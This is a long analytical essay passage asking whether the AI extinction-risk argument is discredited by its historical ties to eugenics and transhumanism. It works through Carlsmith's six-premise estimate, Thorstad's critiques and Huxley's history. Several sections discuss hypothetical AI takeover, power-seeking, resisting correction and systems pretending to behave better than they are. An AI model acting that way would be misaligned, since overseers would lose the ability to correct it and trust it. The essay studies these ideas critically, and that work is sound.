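Some critics might not grant that statistics is sound. Gebru's institute, DAIR, has a web page about the TESCREAL paper that links to Clayton's Nautilus article, which says that many of the theoretical problems with significance tests are "remnants of their original purpose". *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, takes a milder view. Its author long considered racism the least interesting thing about Fisher, but sees a subtler connection between racism and a "fallacy of measurement", in which people confuse what they can measure with what they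 want to know, such as when they treat a test score as if it were intelligence.

Even if both are right, one would still have to examine the test to show that its score isn't the same thing as intelligence, and the flaw would be there whatever Fisher had believed. The history helps by suggesting where to look for flaws. So this criticism supports judging statistical tools by checking them, and some may fail.

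The parallel with statistics holds only if people can check the AI risk argument, which is difficult to establish. Someone who distrusts Yudkowsky, Bostrom and everyone they have influenced must be able to get the evidence, and it must be evidence that could have contradicted the argument. It must also support the argument's conclusion, not just a related claim. Anyone could recompute Pearson's correlations between siblings, but doing so did not show that Britain needed to change who had children.

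The AI risk argument could go wrong in the same way. Outsiders can reproduce specification gaming, in which an AI system meets the literal objective it was given while defeating its purpose. Predicting extinction also requires knowing how capable such systems will become, whether they would resist correction, and whether people could stop them. If the only support for the answers is the judgment of people in the movement, then the comparison with statistics holds for the experiments but not for the prediction of extinction.

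### Yudkowsky on suspect sources

Yudkowsky's July 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy* sets out when origins matter. For example, people trust a move by the chess computer Deep Blue because they understand how its program searches for moves, not because they have checked the move themselves.

Yudkowsky distinguishes what first caused a belief from all the evidence people now have for and against it. The chemist August Kekulé is said to have first seen the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists have since confirmed the structure so thoroughly that it wouldn't matter if the idea had come from random computer images or a fraudulent spiritualist. Without such "clear-cut evidence", Yudkowsky says, an idea's origin does need to be considered, and he advises readers to "suspect ideas you originally got from suspicious sources". Hal Finney, a reader, suggested calling this legitimate use of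 origins the "genetic heuristic".

Clear evidence can make the source of a claim irrelevant, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose members of a community would endorse a claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, their endorsement multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so someone who started at 50 per cent should move to about 53. Now suppose an experiment would give a certain result 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 10 per cent if it were false. That result multiplies the odds by nine and moves the same person from 50 to 90 per cent. A hundred more endorsements from people who all learned the idea from one another would add very little.

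Yudkowsky's essay partly supports the defence. He warns readers to be suspicious of attacks on the origins of beliefs they already dislike, and says that technical arguments, where they exist, "get priority" over speculation about people's motives. Critics who point to the link with eugenics but don't address the technical arguments fail to give them that priority.

But the technical argument for AI risk is not clear-cut evidence, because its steps require judgment. Yudkowsky thinks an idea distorts people's judgment once it is in their heads, because they then find support for it everywhere. The essay's example is people who no longer believe that God wrote the Bible but still consider it full of indispensable ethical wisdom. Yudkowsky says they should be "extremely suspicious" when they find that they still believe something they first learned from a source they have since rejected.

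The rule applies awkwardly to several people in this dispute. Torres told Truthdig that Yudkowsky grew more anxious in the early 2000s about whether the singularity would turn out well. Yudkowsky had changed his mind on the point that matters most, but he still believed that superintelligence would decide humanity's future. Anyone who has since rejected the Extropians' outlook should reconsider that belief from scratch. So should Torres, who left the movement but still expects technology to bring about a catastrophe. They might all be right, but their agreement would be more convincing if they hadn't started with the same outlook.

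*Do we underuse the genetic heuristic*, a 2014 post on LessWrong, expresses surprise that Yudkowsky was so critical of reasoning from origins, since many of his other posts can be read as doing it. Readers of the original essay also defended such reasoning. One pointed out that few people could say how chemists know the structure of benzene, so most are trusting experts. Another imagined a drug company scientist who tests honestly and carefully for the side effect most likely to sink a new drug, but misses a different one because nobody was looking for it. An AI researcher could be just as honest and still test only for the failures that colleagues expect.

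Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of the AI risk argument, and by the standard in his essay, the comparison with statistics defends the argument only where there is evidence that doesn't depend on the community's own judgment. Where there is no such evidence, the same standard makes a suspect origin a reason for less confidence in the argument.

### Shared members and money

Critics can also answer that the charge of genetic fallacy misses much of their case, because they describe the present as well as the past. In the 2023 Truthdig essay, Torres calls the bundle a single entity that stretches from the late 1980s "up to the present", and compares it to neighbouring towns that have sprawled into one another. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on existential risk. One cryptocurrency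 donor gave the latter $665 million. Gebru told Truthdig's audience that AI researchers could once avoid these people, who are now at the forefront of the funding.

Other work supports this picture but doesn't rely on the link to eugenics. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which appeared in First Monday in the same month as the TESCREAL paper, argues that overlapping communities have merged into one whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the effective altruist funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. A small circle of similar donors funds much of the training for new researchers. The article quotes a paper on AI "scheming" whose authors take the risk seriously but warn of groupthink,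 because a small, overlapping set of people writes most of the studies.

This is a good answer to *Against TESCREALISM*. If Thiel donated to the Red Cross, anyone could still count the blankets it delivered. Research is different because funders choose which questions people work on and whose careers continue, and outsiders may not easily see what is missing. Yudkowsky's essay also recommends that, when the evidence isn't clear, people ask how a group forms its beliefs today.

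Still, not all the financial incentives favor alarm. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company held claims about AI's benefits to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism anyway and disclosed the connection. Statistics came from a close circle too, but outsiders still checked the formulas. If researchers with no stake in the movement can repeat an AI experiment, it matters little who paid for the original. The source of funding matters much more for an estimate of the chance of extinction, which nobody can check that way.

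## The view that each premise must be judged separately

A third view is that the origin of a claim matters in proportion to how much the claim depends on judgment that no measurement or agreed procedure can check. Some premises of an argument may depend on such judgment far more than others, so a suspect origin may count heavily against one premise and barely against another. Critics and defenders of the AI risk argument both tend to ask instead whether its origins discredit the argument as a whole.

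### How assumptions carry values into science

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, the philosopher of science Helen Longino explains why data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, a point Hu also made about the prison figures. For example, a correlation between exposure to a hormone and a certain behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only on the assumption that hormones generally regulate the processes they appear in, and aren't just side effects of them. Scientists seldom state such assumptions, and logic and observation alone don't settle them, so social values can affect which ones people judge acceptable. Longino (1996) adds that the same data can support different hypotheses in different contexts. Morton and Tiedemann, for example, drew opposite conclusions from similar skull measurements.

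Longino thinks science is more than a matter of taste because critics can expose a bad assumption if the community gives them somewhere to publish, changes its views in response, keeps to public standards and doesn't reserve authority for a few. But this works badly for assumptions that everyone in the community shares, because nobody there thinks to question them. Longino's remedy is criticism from other communities. If outsiders show that an assumption lacks firm support, the people who hold it can keep it but should "withdraw excessive confidence".

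She offers no scale for how much confidence to withdraw, but a rough one follows from her account. The more a claim depends on assumptions beyond the data, and the less outsiders have tested those assumptions, the more it matters who chose them.

Values can also affect science legitimately. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose work appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), thinks scientists may consider how harmful a mistake would be when deciding how much evidence to demand, but shouldn't accept a theory because they want it to be true. By that standard, the horror of extinction is a good reason to act even if the probability is small, but it shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of that probability.

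### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), divided the AI risk argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability. The premises concern what he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

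| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | Observed progress, plus a forecast |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | Economic observation |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | Experiment, plus a lot of judgment |
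| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Judgment |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | Judgment |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | Judgment, partly about values |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of all six:

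0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the premises. He had never put much weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

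The last column of the table is not Carlsmith's. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also examines the steps one at a time and includes a table matching its own claims to his premises, but it doesn't sort them by how much their origin should matter.

The first two premises are the easiest for a sceptic to check. Anyone can test what existing systems do, and the first premise depends less on forecasting each year. Carlsmith's main doubt about the second was that planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful, and that collections of specialized tools might do the work instead. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which is some evidence that these abilities are useful.

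Experiments on specification gaming support part of the third premise. But the premise also requires that the fault involve seeking power, that it be hard to remove, and that people be tempted to use the system anyway. Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that testing would catch many problems unless the system was actively hiding them.

For the fourth and fifth premises, he had to imagine how companies and governments would react to a series of accidents. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and he expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings. He noted that countries have held back from human cloning and, after accidents, from nuclear power. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected less careful companies to put pressure on the rest. These considerations are sensible,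 but nobody has a procedure for turning them into probabilities of 65 or 40 per cent.

The premises that rest on judgment affect the result more than those that rest on observation. If the first two premises were certain, Carlsmith's estimate would rise only from 5 to about 10 per cent. If the third, fourth and fifth were each half as likely as he thought, at 20, 32.5 and 20 per cent, it would fall eightfold, to about 0.6 per cent. Raising the same three to 60, 80 and 60 per cent would bring it to about 14 per cent. The critics' evidence about shared funders, friends and assumptions therefore bears most on the premises that most affect the estimate.

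### From misbehaviour to a takeover

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examines the step from the experiments to the conclusion. He separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, the second is that many intelligent agents would therefore seek power, and the third is that they would seek so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it.

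Thorstad accepts that designers will sometimes reward the wrong thing, and that a system may carry a goal into situations where it no longer fits. One simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. He denies that such cases show a tendency towards catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is also misaligned, and many of the worst examples involve very simple programs. When he told GPT-4o, an older language model, to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

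This last test is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right action without being disposed to take it, and Carlsmith's worry includes systems that pretend to be better behaved than they are. Thorstad also asks Carlsmith to show more than his argument requires. It requires only that some systems seek power, and many of them together could cause humans to lose control even if none aimed at world domination.

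Thorstad's treatment of the mathematics is more persuasive. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, keeping options open is best for most goals. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among four others. If we count each possible ranking of the five outcomes, without ties, as a goal, then shutting down is best for only a fifth of the goals and staying on is best for the rest.

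Anyone can check the proof, but using it to make a prediction requires assuming that training is at all like shuffling. Thorstad points out that there are far more ways to harm an old lady at a road crossing than to help her across, and that this doesn't make a decently brought-up person likely to harm her. The theorem also defines power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include saving whales. As with Pearson's correlation between siblings, the mathematics is sound, but the conclusion people want to draw from it depends on an assumption the mathematics doesn't supply.

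Thorstad makes an assumption too. He assumes that a highly intelligent system trained on imperfect but reasonable data would learn enough morality to prefer being switched off to disempowering humanity, and nobody has tested this on such a system either.

### The intelligence explosion

Carlsmith relies much less than earlier writers on the idea of an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off a chain of ever more capable successors. Bostrom and Yudkowsky used this idea to argue that one system might quickly surpass every rival and impose its will on humanity.

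Bostrom expressed the process as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort applied to improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Suppose optimization power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. In Bostrom's version of this case, the first doubling takes 7.5 months. By 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the formula gives an infinite value at month 18.

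Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a program's running time shrank to nothing and the rest stayed the same, the program would run only ten times faster.
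- Chips need energy, factories and materials, and their parts are approaching the size of atoms.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance at chess, weather prediction and protein folding.

The argument about chess depends on the choice of scale. Under the Elo rating system, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad's objection to Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance is stronger. Bostrom pointed to the regular doubling of computing capacity and assumed that the effort behind it had stayed roughly constant. According to economists Thorstad cites, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and progress continued only because companies put in far more people and money.

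The philosopher David Chalmers offers a different kind of support, suggesting that a fairly small gap in ability explains why Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that rapid growth would last.

Much of this dispute is about growth rates, and outsiders have data on those. The historical figures reflect the work of human researchers, so extrapolating them to machines that do their own research still takes judgment. But the origin of the idea matters less here than for Carlsmith's guesses about how institutions will respond.

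Without an intelligence explosion, defenders of the argument need stronger support for its other premises. Slower progress gives rival systems time to develop and people time to react. A less powerful system would have to disempower humanity by ordinary means such as hacking, money and weapons, and Thorstad, like Torres, doubts that even nuclear weapons could do enough damage. These difficulties mainly affect Carlsmith's fifth premise. Carlsmith agrees that rapid progress would leave less time to correct failures, but he thinks corrections could also fail if progress were gradual, because competition might keep companies using systems they knew to be unsafe.

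### Powerful AI without all-powerful superintelligence

A person can also expect AI to transform society without accepting that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) do in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They say that the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics both mistakenly treat the pace of technical progress as almost the only thing that matters, and that other people make the opposite mistake of treating present institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, enthusiasts expect AI to cure nearly every disease quickly, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow and ask how to make them faster.

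They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They want a range of defences against AI risk, not just alignment, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

This view is compatible with Carlsmith's first two premises and casts doubt mainly on the fourth and fifth. If AI spreads through society only as fast as institutions adopt it, people have more chances to notice and correct its failures. But slow institutions could also respond slowly to a dangerous system, so the point doesn't clearly favour either side.

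Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and are trying to measure it. They think most existing tests focus on tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI does much worse on open-ended work. In their first trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the trial regularly with newer models, which is a good way to replace part of an inherited assumption with evidence.

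Some assumptions are harder to test. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as if it were a separate species. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, which introduces an abridgement of his report, Carlsmith says that people are learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species". An AI agent that disobeys its instructions is a faulty product on the first view but may be an early sign of a rival on the second. People who hold these views can accept the same experimental result and disagree about what it means, as Longino's account would predict.

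### Shared errors and long multiplications

Critics of AI risk research reasonably object that splitting an argument into six parts doesn't give it six independent supports if people from one community supplied all the probabilities. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a shared error compounds. If Carlsmith's circle makes each of the three middle premises look twice as likely as it should, the final probability is eight times too high. Carlsmith partly concedes this. He writes that the people he discusses AI with most, who are also his friends and colleagues, are "*heavily* selected" for being worried about it, and that he has tried to allow for this but finds it difficult.

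Agreement within the field doesn't settle the matter. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, later revised to about 4. Shah didn't simply copy the numbers, but he and Carlsmith may still have shared assumptions, and Shah was also using Carlsmith's list of premises.

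People who think the risk is higher object that multiplying so many probabilities pushes the answer down. Yudkowsky calls this error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so every extra premise tends to lower the total. Six premises at 90 per cent give 53 per cent, and ten give 35. People may also fail to fully imagine a world where the earlier premises had come true. If power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, the next step might look much more likely than it does now. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if somebody built an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

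*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint about the framing. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, but one could instead ask what would have to go right for people to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. The researcher Nate Soares similarly prefers to think of many separate ways to fail. The choice of framing makes a large difference. For example, a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year adds up to about 39 per cent over fifty years.

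Carlsmith tried to correct for some of this. He added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises, and he rewrote the argument with only three premises, which also gave about 5 per cent. He admits that this was a poor test, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also points out that fewer premises carry the opposite risk, because they can hide how many things have to happen.

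One objection suggests that 5 per cent is too high and the other that it is too low, and the arithmetic doesn't show which error is larger. The list of premises is more useful than the total because it gives people who distrust Carlsmith's circle something specific to investigate. He says that he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that even one premise was false.

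## Julian Huxley and the claimed descent from eugenics

Critics trace the fear of AI back to eugenics through Julian Huxley (1887–1975), a British evolutionary biologist and the first head of UNESCO. He was a eugenicist for most of his life, and he gave transhumanism its name. Gebru and Torres take this as evidence that transhumanism continues the eugenicists' project. But a movement can pass on a word, its members, an aim or a belief about how the world works, and only the last of these could give the AI risk argument a reason to expect disaster.

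### Huxley on eugenics and race

Huxley became a fellow of the Eugenics Society in 1925, joined its council in 1931 and was its president from 1959 to 1962. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, reports that between the wars Huxley supported segregating and sterilizing people then called "feebleminded", wanted society or the state to control who could have children, and urged Britain to copy Sweden's state institute for racial biology.

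Huxley gave the Eugenics Society's Galton Lecture twice. In the first, *Eugenics and Society* (1936), he predicted that eugenics would "inevitably become part of the religion of the future". He also called for "faster reproduction of superior stocks", though he thought this impossible without changes to the social system. He gave the second, *Eugenics in evolutionary perspective*, in June 1962. By Dunér's account, he still wanted to discourage people he considered genetically inferior from having children.

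The label "race science" fits Huxley less well. In 1935 he published *We Europeans* with A. C. Haddon and A. M. Carr-Saunders. According to The Mixed Museum's *‘We Europeans’ (1935)*, the book argued that everyone has mixed ancestry and that people should speak of ethnic groups instead of races. In his lecture the next year, Huxley called Nordic supremacy "a myth like any other myth" and said that German laws about Jewish "blood" had no real biological meaning. He thought intelligence tests were of little use for comparing groups that lived in different conditions, and said nobody could make a scientific claim about inherited mental differences between ethnic groups until those conditions were equal. M. V. Ball had raised much the same objection to the prison death rates in the 1890s.

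Huxley then told his listeners that he did not underrate genetic differences between groups. He considered it "most unlikely" that inherited variation, including variation in intelligence, was spread evenly between classes and ethnic groups. He said that Black people probably had a slightly lower average intelligence, while admitting that nobody had established this scientifically. He saw the flaws in the evidence for race science more clearly than most of his contemporaries, but still made a guess that the evidence couldn't support. Lee and Pearson had similarly given up skull size as a measure but kept their belief in a racial hierarchy.

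Dunér argues that Huxley cared mainly about improving the whole species, not any one group. This makes his eugenics less racial than Morton's science or the Nazis' programme, but he still wanted to sterilize people.

### The word and the 1957 essay

Several histories say that Huxley coined "transhumanism" in 1927. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), a French study of the word, credits Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak with correcting the date to 1951, when Huxley used it in a lecture. Dunér quotes a private note from February 1951 in which Huxley tried out the word. Huxley had been reading T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, in which a character speaks of the suffering by which a human being is "transhumanised".

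Similar words already existed. A translator of Dante used "transhuman" in 1814 for the poet's journey towards heaven. In 1937 the French engineer Jean Coutrot wrote of *transhumanisme*, meaning a way of uniting different kinds of humanism. Coutrot knew Aldous Huxley, so Julian may have heard the word from his brother. Harrison and Wolyniak found that a Canadian writer, W. D. Lighthall, had used it in English in 1940, and thought Huxley had probably read him. Dunér points out that they offer no direct evidence.

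The word "transhumanism" probably didn't come from eugenics, but the aim Huxley attached to it did. In 1936 he said that people resisted artificial insemination and similar methods because they felt unnatural, and that only a new attitude, which one might call religious, would overcome this. Fifteen years after predicting that eugenics would be part of the religion of the future, he wrote in the note, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" Transhumanism was the creed he had been looking for. The documents therefore support the critics on this first link.

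Huxley's essay *Transhumanism*, first published in 1957 and reprinted in 2015, brought the word to a wider audience. He writes that humanity has become the "managing director" of evolution without asking for the job and can't refuse it. He defines transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and predicts that if enough people come to believe in it, the species will be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking Man's.

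The essay doesn't mention machines, computers or artificial minds. It doesn't name eugenics either, although Huxley says that "quality of people, not mere quantity" should be the aim, and anyone who knew his other work would have recognized the idea. Most of his proposals are milder: better education, an end to ugly towns, and instruction in mystical ecstasy, which he thinks people might learn as they learn tennis. He also says people have a duty to promote the welfare of future generations and the advancement of the species. This is the closest the essay comes to longtermism, and many people who have never heard of eugenics would accept at least the duty to future generations.

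Dunér reports that Huxley saw four threats to civilization: the hydrogen bomb, capitalism, nationalism and overpopulation. Huxley also asked how people could keep control of the technology and complex systems they had built, which sounds like a modern worry about AI. But he blamed human beings, whom he considered aggressive, short-sighted and badly suited to modern life, and his remedy was to produce better people. The AI risk argument doesn't depend on these flaws, since well-meaning and clever engineers could also build a system that pursued the wrong goal.

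### From Huxley to the Extropians

In 1965 the American science writer D. S. Halacy took the word "transhuman" from Huxley for *Cyborg: Evolution of the Superman*, a book about people with mechanical parts. Halacy's book was on the reading lists of Fereidoun Esfandiary, a futurist who taught in New York and later changed his name to FM-2030. Esfandiary began using the word in the late 1960s and made it popular, especially with his 1989 book *Are You a Transhuman?* He said only that he must have hit upon it while teaching. Robert Ettinger, who promoted freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972 and later couldn't remember where he had found the term.

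The philosopher Max More started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Bell in 1988 and reviewed FM-2030's book in it. In a 1990 essay he defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition. Huxley's phrase "man remaining man" sounds more modest, but Dunér shows that Huxley sometimes imagined superhumans or even a new species.

More says that Huxley's use of "transhumanism" came to light "years after the term was independently coined" by his own movement. The magazine casts some doubt on this. In 1991 More published a list of futuristic words in which he credited "transhuman" to Huxley and "transhumanism" to himself, although Huxley hadn't invented the first and had used the second in print decades earlier. By 1993 Huxley's name was gone from the list. A book that More recommended alongside the 1990 essay also mentions "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'".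 So More had very likely seen Huxley's name next to the idea, but nobody has shown that he had read the 1957 essay or taken an argument from it. He could easily have added "-ism" to a word that was already in use.

Huxley and the Extropians both wanted to use science to take control of human evolution, and both expected people to become something better. They disagreed about who should be in charge. Huxley was concerned with the species as a whole and for years favoured planning by experts, while More rejected central control and wanted individuals to be free to alter their own bodies. The historian Alison Bashford considers this the only real difference between Huxley's project and the later one.

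The difference over coercion is important because the worst eugenics programmes relied on state coercion. But eugenicists didn't always call for it, and some of their hopes closely resemble those of transhumanists. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer suggested that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child conceived by artificial insemination and eugenic choice. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom genetic enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy. Dunér borrows the historian Nathaniel Comfort's phrase "eugenic impulse" for the wish, common to both periods, to relieve suffering and perfect people. On this view the impulse also drives much of ordinary medicine, so having it doesn't single out transhumanists as the eugenicists' heirs.

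### Two histories of transhumanism

*A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by Bostrom, gives the movement's own account of its origins. He traces transhumanism to rational humanism, the tradition of relying on evidence and critical reason instead of revelation, and names Francis Bacon, Isaac Newton, John Locke and Immanuel Kant among its sources. He sees transhumanism as continuing Bacon's ambition to master nature in order to improve human life. He credits Huxley with the word "transhumanism" but, according to Dunér, doesn't explore Huxley's ideas.

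Critics such as Bashford argue that this account, the story transhumanists tell about themselves, leaves out the embarrassing part, eugenics. The historian Paul Weindling treats Huxley as a bridge between the old eugenics and a newer kind based on molecular biology. Some defenders reject the connection altogether. Natasha Vita-More, a leading transhumanist, calls it a "misconception", and the historian Elise Bohan thinks that Huxley may have used the word "transhumanism" in something like its modern sense but developed none of the movement's core ideas.

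Dunér's book is the most detailed study of the question, and it supports neither side completely. She disagrees with Bohan because Huxley wrote about conscious evolution, its accelerating pace and the need to overcome human limits decades before More. She also objects to tracing transhumanism back to the Enlightenment. Thinkers of that period hoped to improve society, but they couldn't have thought of humanity as an unfinished species, because that idea came with the theory of evolution. Later transhumanists ignored Huxley partly because eugenics was an embarrassment and partly because they were futurists who liked to think they had no predecessors.

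Yet she also thinks the movement would probably have taken the same course if Huxley had never coined the word, because the technology and culture that produced it were much larger than one man. The website Critical Posthumanism lists several other possible forerunners, including the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov, H. G. Wells and the scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. The movement looks more closely tied to eugenics if its founder is Huxley, a president of the Eugenics Society, than if it is Bacon, a hero of science. Choosing Wells or Haldane would still link it to eugenics, because both supported some form of eugenics at one time or another. Such support was common among progressive British intellectuals between the wars, so people find eugenics in a movement's ancestry partly because they look at that time and place.

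### From enhancement to the danger of AI

Transhumanism took its interest in machines from sources other than Huxley. In 1962 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke argued that computers would carry evolution forward and that "the tool we have invented is our successor". From 1975 the L5 group, a circle of futurists in Arizona, attracted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and many of its regulars later joined the Extropians. The new transhumanists thought that intelligence needn't be human, or even biological. Dunér identifies this as a break with Huxley, who never imagined a future without organic life.

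But they were not afraid of it. *Extropy* promised intelligent machines, material abundance and vastly expanded minds. More made "dynamic optimism" one of the movement's principles, and other contributors dismissed overpopulation and environmental damage as scares. Anyone who absorbed this outlook would have expected superintelligence to be wonderful.

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for superintelligence. He took part in the Extropians' mailing list and in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to create superintelligence as soon as possible. He later wrote that he had assumed a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he had decided that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have any goal at all, so somebody would have to work out how to give it a good one before building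 it. The argument that AI is dangerous rests on this claim, and Yudkowsky reached it by giving up a belief he had held as an enthusiast, which is the opposite of what one would expect if he had simply inherited it.

Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce in 1998. His 2002 paper on existential risk, which mentions "dysgenic pressures", also describes a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked. The example depends only on a very powerful machine that takes its instructions literally, not on heredity, human quality or any ranking of people. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had approached the possibility of such a machine from computing and mathematics.

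Transhumanism brought Yudkowsky and Bostrom together with other people who took superhuman machines seriously when most academics didn't, and it encouraged them to see the arrival of those machines as the turning point of history. If the Extropians overestimated how soon or how completely AI would surpass people, some of that error may have survived in the AI risk argument, but it would have come from futurism rather than eugenics.

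A critic might look for an older source of the AI risk argument in Huxley's theory of progress. Huxley thought that evolution had moved in leaps from matter to life and from life to mind, and that it was speeding up. He ranked organisms from lower to higher, and the higher ones had more control over their environment and depended on it less. An intelligence explosion looks like another such leap, and the fear that a more intelligent AI would control people resembles Huxley's link between rank and control. Whether the AI risk argument needs a ranking of minds is a separate question. Dunér warns that similar ideas needn't have a common history, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from machines that design better machines. Nobody has produced a text in which Yudkowsky or Bostrom draws on Huxley's theory to argue that AI is dangerous.

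Transhumanism had a more direct influence on what the field counts as a catastrophe. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom distinguished "bangs", in which intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly, from "crunches", in which people survive but permanently lose the chance to become posthuman. A crunch is a disaster on the scale of a bang only to someone who shares something like the transhumanists' aim. Bostrom classed dysgenic pressures as a crunch and a badly programmed superintelligence as a bang.

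## Whether outside researchers reached the same worry independently

Bostrom was not the first person to describe a badly instructed machine destroying its makers. If people outside the transhumanist movement reached the same argument on their own, the movement's ancestry can't be what makes it persuasive. If they learned it from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, their agreement adds much less. There are three possibilities for each person:

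- no contact: they reached the view without knowing transhumanists or their writings;
- own reasons: they knew the movement's arguments but hold the view because of evidence or reasoning from elsewhere;
- adoption: they took over the movement's arguments.

A researcher may have taken one premise from other people and have their own reasons for another. Researchers who never met a transhumanist may also have got the idea from each other, in which case they count as one independent source, not several.

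### Turing, Wiener and Good

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing told a BBC radio audience that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should then expect them to take control. He pointed out that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. This was 37 years before the first issue of *Extropy*, so Turing belongs in the no-contact group. But his expectation that machines would surpass people is only the start of the AI risk argument. He didn't say what the machines would want or why their taking control would be a disaster.

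Turing took the image of machines in control from the English novelist Samuel Butler, whom Wiener also cited nine years later. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, starts with Butler's 1863 article "Darwin among the Machines". Butler predicted that machines would acquire a self-acting power equivalent to intellect and leave people as "the inferior race", and he called for the destruction of every machine. His version of the fear does depend on ranking beings as higher and lower. He wrote the article twenty years before Galton named eugenics, when many Victorians were applying Darwin's theory to whatever subjects interested them.

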